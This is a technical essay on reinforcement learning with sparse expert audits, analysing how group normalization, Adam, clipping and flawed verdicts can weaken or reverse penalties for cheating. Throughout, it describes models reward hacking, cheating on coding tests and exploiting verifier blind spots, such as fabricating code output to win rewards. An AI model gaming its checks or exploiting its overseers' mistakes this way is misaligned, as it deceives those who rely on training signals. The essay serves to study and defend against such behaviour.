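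The penalty also shrinks the differences among the other answers. Before the audit, the normalized advantages of a cheat and an honest failure differ by 1.87. After an audit catches one cheat, the advantage is 0.59 for each of the three uncaught cheats and 0.17 for each failure, a difference of 0.42. A correct answer gets the same reward as an uncaught cheat, 1.2, so its lead over a failure would shrink just as much. Training on this group now mainly teaches the model to avoid the caught answer.

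Lower audit rates make this worse, and the weighting that was meant to make up for rare audits can't do so here. Li and colleagues show that as the audit rate approaches zero, the average push returns to its unaudited value, whatever the penalty for a caught cheat. For this group, their bound implies that at an audit rate of 1% no penalty can bring the average push below +0.43.

### When normalization counts wins instead of averaging rewards

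Auditing a prompt's answers together doesn't help in this group. The normalized push is −0.468 if the experts audit all four cheats and +0.468 if they audit none, so its average is $0.468 \times (1 - 2q)$ for an audit probability of $q$, or +0.206 at 28%. The formula doesn't include the size of the penalty, so dividing the penalty by the audit rate has no effect. Experts would have to audit the group more than half the time for the average push to discourage cheating.

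*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) derives a general form of this result from a different problem. To save money, a trainer may run an expensive tool once and give its result to every output in the group that calls it. Suppose one action always earns 0.9. Another uses the tool and earns 1 in 80% of groups and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.8 and is the worse choice. In a group where both occur, the rewards take only two values, and normalization removes the size of the gap between them. The average update therefore follows the chance that the tool action earns more than the other minus the chance that it earns less, which is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and training moves toward the worse action.

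With 64 outputs split evenly between the two actions on average, Gupta's normalized update is +0.298 in favour of the tool, while the centred update is −0.025, as it should be. Sharing the result is only one cause of the reversal. With a separate tool result for each output, the normalized update still favours the tool in groups of up to 16, but has the right sign in groups of 32 and 64. Gupta calculated these numbers by exact summation, without training a model, so they establish that the bias exists but not how often it matters in practice.

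Cheating under random audits is much like Gupta's unreliable tool. It gets a higher reward than an honest failure when the experts don't catch it, which is most of the time, and a much lower one when they do.

With normalization, the choice between auditing answers separately and auditing the group as a whole also affects the average update, whereas with centring it affected only the noise. Li and colleagues calculate the effect for a group of 16 answers with eight cheats, two correct answers and six failures, in which experts audit 40% of the passing answers. If a caught cheat gets a reward of 0, auditing the group as a whole is slightly better, with an average push toward cheating of 0.116 compared with 0.132 for separate audits. If a caught cheat gets −11.5, separate audits are much better, with −0.149 compared with 0.033. A trainer who chose the better option for one penalty could therefore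 easily have the wrong one for another.

### A test of normalization in training

Li and colleagues trained two models in Countdown-Code using the weighted penalty from the example, one with centred advantages and one with normalized advantages. Both started from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its outputs and trained for 40 steps. In the last ten steps, the cheating rate was 0.82% with centred advantages and 19.06% with normalized ones.

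This fits the arithmetic, since a push close to zero should leave the amount of cheating roughly unchanged. But there was only one run of each kind, and the normalized run produced more correct outputs in its last ten steps (42.5%, compared with 38.7% in the centred run). That difference might be due to chance, or it might arise because normalization bounds every advantage and so limits the damage from a single unlucky draw.

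Even with a full audit, normalization changes what the model is trained to do. In a group of eight answers with one right, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by 2.8, compared with 1.9 when four are right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard prompts get more weight than those the model gets right about half the time. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), normalized training with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$ on each prompt instead of the success rate $s$. The slope of this function is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so the same small improvement counts about five times as much on the harder prompt. A trainer may want that emphasis, but the quantity being raised is no longer the average reward that the audits were supposed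 to estimate.

### The Adam optimizer

An optimizer turns gradients into changes of the parameters. Most trainers use Adam or a close relative such as AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$). It then changes the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were ten times larger, both parts of the fraction would be ten times larger and the step would stay the same.

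Suppose a full audit would give a parameter the same gradient $g$ at every update. With random audits, it instead gets $g/p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The average gradient is still $g$, but the average square is

$$p \times \frac{g^2}{p^2} = \frac{g^2}{p},$$

so the average step is about

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2/p}} = \pm\,\eta\sqrt{p},$$

with the same sign as $g$. A full audit would give a step of $\pm\eta$. Adam therefore shrinks the average step by a factor of $\sqrt{p}$, to 22% of its full size at an audit rate of 5% and to 10% at a rate of 1%. Leaving out the division by $p$ would produce the same step, since Adam ignores the overall scale.

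This calculation assumes that the gradient changes little over the period over which Adam averages, that each update gets either all of its feedback or none, and that $\epsilon$ is negligible. It also assumes that Adam averages squared gradients over a period much longer than the gap between audited updates, so that $\sqrt{v}$ hardly varies.

When a batch contains many audits, how much the average step shrinks depends on the noise in the whole batch. In the running example with a centred reward, the average push is 0.064 and its standard error with 50 audits is 0.031. The average step is about 90% of its noise-free size with 50 audits and 54% with five. Large networks are usually closer to the $\sqrt{p}$ rule, because the gradient of most parameters is mostly noise even under a full audit.

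Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, so audits can shrink some steps more than others, and raising the learning rate $\eta$ doesn't correct the imbalance. Suppose the tests push two parameters by +1 at each update, one toward neat formatting and one toward the shortcut. Experts have no objection to the formatting, and a full audit would change the push on the shortcut to −1. If they audit 5% of updates, the correction on those updates is $-2/0.05 = -40$. The shortcut parameter's gradient is then +1 in nineteen updates out of twenty and −39 in the other. Its average is −1, but Adam divides this by the gradient's root mean square, which is 8.8. The average step is therefore only $-0.11\eta$, while the formatting parameter still moves by $+\eta$. The model unlearns the shortcut, but relative to the formatting it does so about nine times more slowly than under a full audit.

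If Adam's memory is too short, the direction can be wrong as well. Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs set Adam to average squared gradients over roughly the last 100 updates. Suppose experts audited only one update in a thousand, at even intervals, so the correction was −2,000. Its large square would shrink Adam's steps just after the correction, but the steps would grow again as the square faded from the average. Each correction would move the parameter about $10\eta$ away from the shortcut, and the updates before the next correction would move it about $139\eta$ back toward it. With no memory at all, Adam's steps would depend only on the sign of the latest gradient, as in the sign-only procedure above.

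Li and colleagues note that under adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the average gradient no longer determines the average parameter step. They had a related problem with Moya and colleagues' projected audit correction, which in its original form destroyed the policy within one step in Countdown-Code. They had to redefine the projection to account for AdamW's rescaling, and the method's guarantees don't cover the redefined version.

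### Limits on gradients and rewards

Many trainers also scale any gradient longer than a threshold down to that length. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a full audit would give a gradient of length 0.5. At an audit rate of 5%, an audited update has a gradient of length 10, which the software cuts to 1. The average over all updates is then $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, a tenth of the correct size.

The outcome is worse if a cheap judge supplies a reward at every update. Let the tests push toward the shortcut by 0.5, and let a full audit change this to −0.5. The weighted correction is −20, so an audited update has a gradient of −19.5, which the software cuts to −1. The average is

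$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times (-1) = +0.425,$$

and the model learns the shortcut. Without the limit, the average would be −0.5.

Both cases assume that audits affect only one update in twenty. If every batch of 1,000 outputs instead contains about 50 audits, the corrections largely average out within the batch before the software applies the limit. A limit that every gradient exceeds distorts the balance between rewards and penalties less than one that only gradients from audited batches exceed, because it shortens updates with and without audits.

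Limiting the rewards themselves is riskier, since the software does it before any averaging. In the running example, the tests pass 70% of honest outputs and 90% of shortcut outputs, while experts would pass 60% and 20%. Suppose the software raises any reward below −5 to −5. A caught error then loses 6 points instead of 20, and the average rewards are

$$0.7 - 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 6 = 0.67 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 - 0.05 \times 0.7 \times 6 = 0.69.$$

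The shortcut now scores higher than the honest method, although its true average is 0.2 and the honest method's is 0.6. A lower limit of −6 would have narrowly preserved the correct order.

Capping the weights has the same effect. Nomand and colleagues show that, in their setting, a cap below the inverse of the selection probability keeps only a fraction of each term, equal to the cap times that probability. At an audit rate of 5%, a cap of 6 keeps $6 \times 0.05 = 30\%$ of the correction.

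A cap is harmless if audits are the only source of reward and the audit rate is constant, because every success then loses the same share of its weight. Differing audit rates make it harmful. In the earlier case, experts audited 20% of the suspicious shortcut outputs and 5% of the honest ones, so the weights were 5 and 20. With a cap of 5, an honest output earns $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 5 = 0.15$ on average and a shortcut output earns $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 5 = 0.2$, so the shortcut again earns more reward because it is audited more often.

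### Ratio clipping in PPO

Trainers often update the policy several times on the same batch of outputs. To keep the policy from moving too far, PPO and GRPO track how much each token's probability has changed since the policy produced it. With the common limit of 20%, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

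At the first update, no probability has changed yet, so clipping has no effect. After that, as Nomand and colleagues note, the clipped objective differs from the plain policy gradient by design.

Suppose experts catch one of twenty accepted errors in a batch, and each error is a single token with its own adjustable probability. With no baseline, the caught error has an advantage of −19 and the nineteen others have an advantage of 1 each, so the downward and upward effects cancel at the first update. If the trainer keeps updating on this batch until clipping stops every token, the caught error ends up about 20% less likely and the others about 20% more likely. The weight of −19 makes the caught error reach the clipping limit sooner but doesn't lower its probability any further.

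If other updates have made the caught error more likely than it was at the start, PPO still applies the penalty because the policy has moved the wrong way, so even a late verdict can have its full effect. But if the error's probability has already fallen by more than 20%, the verdict has no effect.

Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Their Countdown-Code runs made two, so clipping could affect only the second. Those runs also used AdamW and a gradient limit of 1, so even the centred run's parameter steps were not exactly unbiased. That run still removed most of the cheating, which suggests that these departures weren't severe there. However, the experts' stand-in checked more than 30 outputs per step in that run, and a much lower audit rate would be a harder test.

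### Learned value functions

PPO usually takes its baseline from a *value function*, a network that predicts the expected reward from any point in an output. When this network serves only as a baseline, its prediction errors add noise to the gradient estimate but no bias.

However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes generalized advantage estimation, a standard PPO method that also uses the learned values to compute the advantages. At the usual settings, it partly replaces the final reward with predictions made later in the same output. If the predicted value rises after the model chooses the shortcut, that choice gets credit for the rise, even if the prediction is wrong.

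A value function trained directly on weighted rewards is likely to misrank some outputs. Suppose it has seen 100 honest outputs and 100 shortcut outputs, and experts audited 5% of them. An honest output has a 3% chance of receiving a reward of 20, and a shortcut output has a 1% chance. A network that fits the average rewards perfectly would rate the shortcut higher in about 9% of cases and rate the two equally in another 13%. The trainer would then apply the mistaken ranking to unaudited outputs too, until further audits corrected it.

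Some training losses would also bias the predictions. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average, which is 0.6 for the honest method and 0.2 for the shortcut. Absolute error is less sensitive to extreme values, but a network trained to minimize it predicts the median, which is 0 for both methods because at least 97% of each method's weighted rewards are 0.

It is better to weight the training loss than the reward. Each audited output then keeps its reward of 0 or 1, rather than 0 or 20, and counts 20 times in the fit, while unaudited outputs don't count. Nomand and colleagues train their predictor of correct answers this way. With about five audits of each method, the standard error of the predicted gap falls from 0.39 to about 0.28.

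### Keeping the update close to linear

The simplest remedy for group normalization is to turn it off. Liu and colleagues proposed this for ordinary training with automatic verifiers and called the method Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". They derive the policy gradient with the group's average reward as the baseline and conclude that it should not include the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the resulting advantages are the same, up to a constant factor, as those from a baseline that averages only the rewards of the other outputs in the group.

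Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each output. That division is linear in the reward, so random audits still match a full audit on average, but both are biased by it. A penalty of −19 spread over 10,000 tokens is a tenth as strong per token as the same penalty spread over 1,000, so training discourages bad outputs less when they are long. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO even after the reward had begun to level off, while wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. Trainers can't assume that their software avoids this bias, because Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the published PPO formula doesn't include it.

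A trainer can keep the advantages at a steady size by dividing them by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the more common practice in reinforcement learning. In a Countdown-Code batch of 256 outputs with 64 cheats, experts would catch about 18, give or take four, and the standard deviation would typically vary by about 10% from draw to draw. Dividing by it is then almost the same as dividing by a constant, so little bias remains.

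Centring needs care if no cheap judge scores the unaudited outputs and the trainer compares only the audited ones with each other. Nomand and colleagues use the fact that a centred gradient is an average over pairs of outputs, with each pair contributing the difference between its two rewards. A pair is available only if both outputs were audited, so its weight has to be the inverse of the probability of auditing both. If audits are independent, with a rate of 20% for suspicious outputs and 5% for the rest, the weight is 25 for two suspicious outputs, 100 for a mixed pair and 400 for two ordinary ones. At a uniform rate of 5%, only about 6% of groups of eight contain at least two audited outputs. Keeping every output in the group and weighting each reward separately is usually better.

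Trainers can also keep normalization and apply the correction after it. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) proposed this in a blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*, which Li and colleagues describe. The trainer first computes each output's normalized advantage from the cheap rewards, $A^{\text{cheap}}$. With probability $q$, experts then audit every output in the group that passed the cheap test, and the trainer computes the normalized advantages again from the corrected rewards, $A^{\text{full}}$. The advantage used for training is

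$$A^{\text{cheap}} + \frac{Z}{q}\big(A^{\text{full}} - A^{\text{cheap}}\big),$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the experts audited the group and 0 otherwise. This is the doubly robust formula with advantages in place of rewards, so it averages $A^{\text{full}}$.

In the group of eight, a cheat's advantage is +0.94 before an audit and −0.94 after a full one, a change of −1.87. If groups are audited with probability 28%, the change is divided by 0.28, so a cheat in an audited group gets $0.94 - 1.87/0.28 = -5.75$. The average over audited and unaudited groups is $0.72 \times 0.94 + 0.28 \times (-5.75) = -0.94$, which matches the full-audit advantage, as required. The push on cheating also averages −0.468, the same as under a full audit, whereas weighting the rewards before normalization gave +0.016.

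If the training software normalizes these advantages a second time, it shrinks the −5.75 and the bias returns, so Li and colleagues switched that step off. The correction is still noisy. Each cheat's advantage has a mean of −0.94 and a standard deviation of 3.0, and all the cheats in a group share the same draw, so generating more answers to the same prompt doesn't reduce the noise.

In their calculations for coding agents, Sakib and colleagues reduced this noise by auditing groups more often when many of their attempts passed. In three training runs by Li and colleagues, the group-level correction reduced late-stage cheating in Countdown-Code to between 0.35% and 2.19%.

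This correction accounts only for group normalization. Adam and the clipping steps still act on the large numbers it produces. The main protection is to include enough audits in every update that no single verdict dominates. The trainer can also raise the limits on rewards and gradients until audited batches rarely reach them, and make only one update per batch so that ratio clipping stays inactive.

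Before a long run, a trainer can check whether these measures are enough. Nomand and colleagues tested their weights on a fixed set of complete answers by simulating 50,000 random selections and comparing the average result with the one from the full set. A trainer could do the same for the whole training procedure. Experts would audit every output in one batch, and the software would repeatedly hide most of the verdicts at random, compute the parameter step each time from the same starting point, and average the steps. If that average differs in direction from the step under a full audit, some part of the procedure is distorting the signal, and switching the parts off one at a time would identify which. Auditing a batch of 256 outputs at ten minutes each would take about 43 hours of expert time.

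## When the expert's verdict is wrong

Such a check shows whether training follows the experts' verdicts, but training can follow wrong verdicts too. The damage from wrong verdicts depends partly on how often experts make mistakes, but more on whether those mistakes depend on what the model wrote.

A lawyer who scores briefs out of 100 may be a few points too high or too low, with no tendency either way. An expert who only passes or fails outputs may pass a fixed share of the bad ones and fail a fixed share of the good ones. Mistakes may also follow a pattern, for example if the expert trusts any brief that cites many cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid these mistakes, but not random ones.

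### Random noise in a score

If the errors in an expert's scores average zero for every output, they leave the average gradient unchanged and only add noise, but the weighting amplifies that noise. At an audit rate of $p$, errors with variance $\sigma^2$ add $\sigma^2/p$ to the variance of the weighted reward, which is $20\sigma^2$ when $p$ is 5%.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this kind of noise within a GRPO group. When all eight outputs in a group are scored and the errors are as large as the real differences between the outputs, an output one standard deviation better than the group's average gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time. Training therefore discourages that output in about one group out of seven.

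Errors in pass-or-fail verdicts on a given output can't average out to zero, because a mistake can only lower a good output's reward or raise a bad one's.

### Verdicts that flip at constant rates

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an expert passes a bad output (the false-positive rate), and $\beta$ the probability that an expert fails a good one (the false-negative rate). Suppose that both are the same for all outputs. If $R$ is the true reward and $\tilde R$ the verdict, then

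$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R] = \alpha(1-R) + (1-\beta)R = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,R.$$

The constant $\alpha$ raises every output's average reward equally, so it drops out of the average gradient just as a baseline does. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{Z}{p}\,\tilde R\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\nabla J(\theta).$$

The average gradient shrinks but keeps its direction as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. At exactly 1, experts pass good and bad outputs at the same rate, so the average gradient is zero. Above 1, training makes the model worse.

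In the running example, the true average rewards are 0.6 for the honest method and 0.2 for the shortcut. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, these averages become $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.52$ and $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.24$. The average push toward the honest method falls from 0.064 to 0.045, but the model still learns that method.

The constant cancels only if it applies to every output. Suppose experts audit only outputs that the tests accept, as in Moya and colleagues' scheme. An accepted error earns 0.1 on average, because experts miss it 10% of the time, while an output that the tests reject earns 0. Training therefore slightly favours accepted errors over rejected outputs.

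Mistakes matter more with grades than with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose one method always produces mediocre work worth 0.5, while another produces excellent work worth 1 in 40% of cases and worthless work in the rest, averaging 0.4. If a hurried expert gives mediocre work a 0 half the time and makes no other mistakes, the first method's average grade falls to 0.25, below the second's 0.4. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes the same general point, that misread rewards can change which policy is best.

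### Undoing the flips

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, dealt with such mistakes by listing the probability that each true reward turns into each observed one, and then inverting that table. For a pass-or-fail verdict, this gives

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta},$$

whose average is the true reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. A good output gets a pass 80% of the time, which averages 1, and a bad output gets one 10% of the time, which averages 0.

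The division also enlarges the noise. With perfect verdicts and a centred reward, the variance for the honest method was $0.24/0.05 = 4.8$. Flawed verdicts pass 52% of honest outputs, so the corrected reward has a variance of

$$\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{0.7^2 \times 0.05} = 10.2,$$

and the trainer needs about 2.1 times as many audits for the same accuracy.

A good cheap judge doesn't reduce the noise from the expert's mistakes. A judge that was wrong about 5% of honest outputs brought the variance down to 1.19 when the expert was always right. With these flip rates, the variance goes back up to 6.6, because the expert's mistakes add their full variance divided by $p$.

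El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tested the correction by flipping correct rewards at known rates. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school mathematics problems without group normalization, and the model reached 74.3% with clean rewards. The table sets their results beside the number of audits that the variance formula implies for the honest method in the running example:

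| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $1-\alpha-\beta$ | Audits needed, relative to perfect verdicts | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 104 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

The correction only rescales the update, as dividing by a constant audit rate does. It therefore matters mainly when the reward is weighed against something of fixed size, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, uncorrected flips make training settle at a lower success rate, however long it runs.

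Some of their results need another explanation. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected rewards at the second row's flip rates, but only 65.7% with clean ones. Flipping rewards and then correcting them can't add information, so either the larger, noisier rewards helped in some other way or the difference is partly luck. The noise also hurt some models much more than others. On harder mathematics problems, flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4 cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9% but barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's.

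The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another. Group normalization cancels this because it produces the same advantages with or without the correction, so the trainer has to turn normalization off or replace it.

### Finding out how often experts are wrong

The correction requires the two rates, and measuring them requires outputs whose true quality is known. By El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, estimating $1-\alpha-\beta$ to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 good outputs and 1,800 bad ones when the true value is 0.7. At ten minutes each, that is 600 hours of expert time. El Mansouri and colleagues made their bad examples by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working code. A company could do the same, but planted faults are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so the measured $\alpha$ would be too low.

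Wang, Liu and Li estimate error rates from repeated observations of the same reward, which works only if the true reward is fixed. Two experts who each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently, will disagree on 18% of outputs, so we can calculate their error rate from how often they disagree. But if both make the same mistakes, they will never disagree, and the estimated error rate will be zero.

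*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses what amounts to a random audit. A rule-based program checks mathematics answers and sometimes rejects correct ones because of their format. A small language model rechecks a random share of the rejections, and the trainer divides the number overturned by that share to estimate how many rejections were wrong. Suppose the program accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and rechecking 60 of the rejections, or 10%, overturns ten. Then about $10/0.1 = 100$ rejections were wrong. If all 400 accepted answers are counted as correct, the estimate of $\beta$, the share of correct answers that the program rejects, is $100/500 = 20\%$.

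Cai and colleagues used this estimate in a simpler correction that needs only $\beta$. An accepted answer gets a reward of $\beta$ and a rejected one gets $\beta - 1$. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the program's uncorrected rewards. Letting a language model judge every answer did worse than the program for all four models, and one ended up less accurate than before training.

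These gains don't show that the correction removed a bias. Counting answers as $\beta$ and $\beta - 1$ is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of $1 - \beta$ from the program's verdict, which doesn't change the average gradient. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the baseline can still affect real training, which uses small batches and clipping.

Their hardest test supports the same conclusion. They made the false-negative rate depend on the answer's format, 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Ordinary training lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while both corrections raised it above 31%. A correction that uses the same pair of error rates for every format can't remove a bias between formats, so the improvement probably came mostly from other changes to the update, such as dropping group normalization.

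### Mistakes that the policy can exploit

Suppose that shortcut code looks polished, and that hurried experts pass 60% of the shortcut outputs that don't work but judge honest outputs perfectly. The honest method still earns 0.6, but the shortcut earns $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$, so training favours the shortcut.

When the model uses the honest method for 20% of its outputs, experts in this example wrongly pass about 53% of all bad outputs. If they made mistakes at that rate regardless of the method, the average reward would be 0.81 for the honest method and 0.63 for the other, so the model would learn the honest method. In the example, the error rate depends on the method, and training favors the other method even though the overall error rate is the same. The flip-rate correction can't fix this because it subtracts the same number from both averages and divides both by the same number,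 which preserves their order.

More generally, let $e(x,y)$ be the amount by which experts overrate an output on average. The average gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[e(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term pushes the policy toward outputs that experts overrate. If $e$ is the same for every output, this term is zero. Otherwise the policy can gain reward either by doing better work or by doing work that experts overrate, and it will do more of whichever increases its reward more.

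More audits by the same experts reduce the noise but don't change the second term, so the model learns the experts' mistake more reliably. In this example, the average push is 0.013 toward the shortcut. About two-thirds of batches push the model that way when 50 of the 1,000 outputs in each batch are audited, and about 98% do when all 1,000 are.

A rising pass rate doesn't show that the work is improving either. Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which reward rises while correctness falls, and it also applies to a fallible expert. Suppose experts pass half of all outputs and are wrong about a fifth of those passes. If training raises the pass rate by one percentage point and the share of passes that are wrong by two points, the share of correct outputs rises by 0.8 points from the first change and falls by about one point from the second.

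Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, before language models were trained this way. Sensor errors or software bugs may change the rewards their agent observes, so it may prefer a situation where a broken sensor reports the maximum reward to one that is really good. They found that standard methods do poorly even under strong simplifying assumptions and with attempts to allow for the corruption.

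Everitt and colleagues examine the remedy of giving the agent richer data, as in semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which can sometimes deal with systematic errors completely. For expert audits, this means adding evidence that isn't affected by the experts' blind spot, such as the judgment of a different kind of specialist or the results of running the code for a month. They also consider randomizing the agent's behaviour so that it optimizes the corrupted reward less strongly, but choosing audits at random doesn't have that effect.

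### What patterned errors did in training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and patterned errors directly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756" for 500 steps. Both started with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. The researchers then added particular mistakes to the verifier:

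| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Random flips, at rates of up to 50% | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Rejecting correct answers in a common format | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Accepting answers that are close enough | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepting any answer that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepting any answer that contains "python" | Accuracy collapses to nearly zero |

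The two words had different effects because the models learned the habits associated with each word. With "Certainly", they put the word before mostly correct reasoning. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so training rewarded them for skipping the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Rewarding a phrase did the most harm if the phrase was already common and usually appeared with wrong answers. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear as the model learned to do the sums.

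The verifier's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well the models would do. Accuracy levelled off when the verifier accepted answers that were off by a certain amount in either direction. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it made strictly fewer mistakes at first, but the models did worse, probably because training pushed every answer the same way.

Wrongly failing good outputs was much less harmful. In one run, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. This suggests that experts should fail an output when they are unsure, unless that would mean failing every output in a subject, since the model would then learn nothing about that subject.

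The researchers also tried using a perfect verifier on some steps. Using it on one step in ten recovered most of the lost accuracy when accuracy had only levelled off, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" took one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This is a harsh test of sparse checking, because the perfect verdicts replaced the flawed ones without being divided by their frequency.

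The researchers planted these simple errors in an arithmetic task. An expert's blind spots will usually be harder for a policy to find than a single word, but nobody will have listed them in advance.

### Why random rewards sometimes work

One well-known result seems to suggest that it hardly matters whether verdicts are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on the MATH-500 problems. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for matching incorrect answers by 24.1.

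A random reward passes good and bad outputs equally often, so $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and the average policy gradient is zero. The model's improvement therefore didn't come from information in the rewards. *Spurious Rewards* traces the gain to ratio clipping, which can reinforce a model's existing habits even when the reward is uninformative. If one of those habits is a good way of doing mathematics, the model improves. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probability over outputs.

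Others suspect that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same kinds of reward on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards gave unstable results and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports no discernible gain on LiveMathBench, whose questions had not leaked. Both explanations can be true, since recalling a memorized answer is also a habit that training can strengthen.

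The effect depends heavily on the model and even on chance. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), such rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 on random rewards with many different random seeds. One run, trained on multiple-choice questions unrelated to mathematics, went from 18.5% to 86.5% in 100 steps, but it scored zero under strict marking because the model never put its answers in the required format. Another run reached 86.0% and then fell to 22.5%.

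Part of a reported gain can also come from measuring the original model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardized results for the same models. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an untrained model answered 200 problems twice and appeared to have learned six and forgotten nine. Fluctuations of that size can't explain a gain of 21 points, but they are a good reason to include an untrained model in any comparison of small gains.

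Careful verdicts are still just as important for audits. A company pays for audits because its model has a habit that the cheap judge rewards and experts would reject. Strengthening existing habits at random is as likely to reinforce that habit as to weaken it. A trainer who avoids ratio clipping by making only one update per batch would also lose this source of improvement.

### One careful verdict or several quick ones

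Suppose an expert has 50 minutes. She can judge one output carefully and be wrong 5% of the time, whether it is good or bad, or judge five different outputs for ten minutes each and be wrong 20% of the time. If about half of all outputs are good and her errors are random, a verdict is worth $(1-\alpha-\beta)^2$ times as much for training as a perfect one, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are her error rates on good and bad outputs. The careful verdict is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ perfect verdicts, and the five quick ones together are worth $5 \times 0.6^2 = 1.8$, more than twice as much.

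Five experts could instead each spend ten minutes on the same output and vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. The majority verdict is worth 0.78, about the same as the single careful verdict and less than half the total for five quick verdicts on different outputs.

In practice, votes on the same output are worth even less because experts tend to make the same mistakes. If any two verdicts have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ of them carry about as much information as

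$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used this formula to study rule-based checkers that graded eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.53, so eight verdicts were worth only 1.7. Some of this may reflect how hard each problem was, which the study didn't separate from the checkers' own weaknesses. Xin also cites a panel of nine language-model judges that was worth about two independent votes. A panel of five experts with the same correlation of 0.53 would be worth 1.6.

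Spreading quick verdicts over different outputs doesn't solve this if the errors follow a pattern. In the example with polished shortcuts, quick verdicts give the shortcut an average reward of 0.68, no matter how many are collected. A single careful verdict is very noisy, but careful verdicts average 0.2 if the extra 40 minutes are enough for the expert to see through the polish.

The company therefore needs to find out which kind of error its experts make. It can carefully review a random sample of the quickly judged outputs and compare the quick and careful verdicts separately for each kind of output. If quick reviewers are wrong about equally often on every kind, quick reviews are the better choice. If they are much too generous to one kind, the company should pay for careful reviews of at least that kind.

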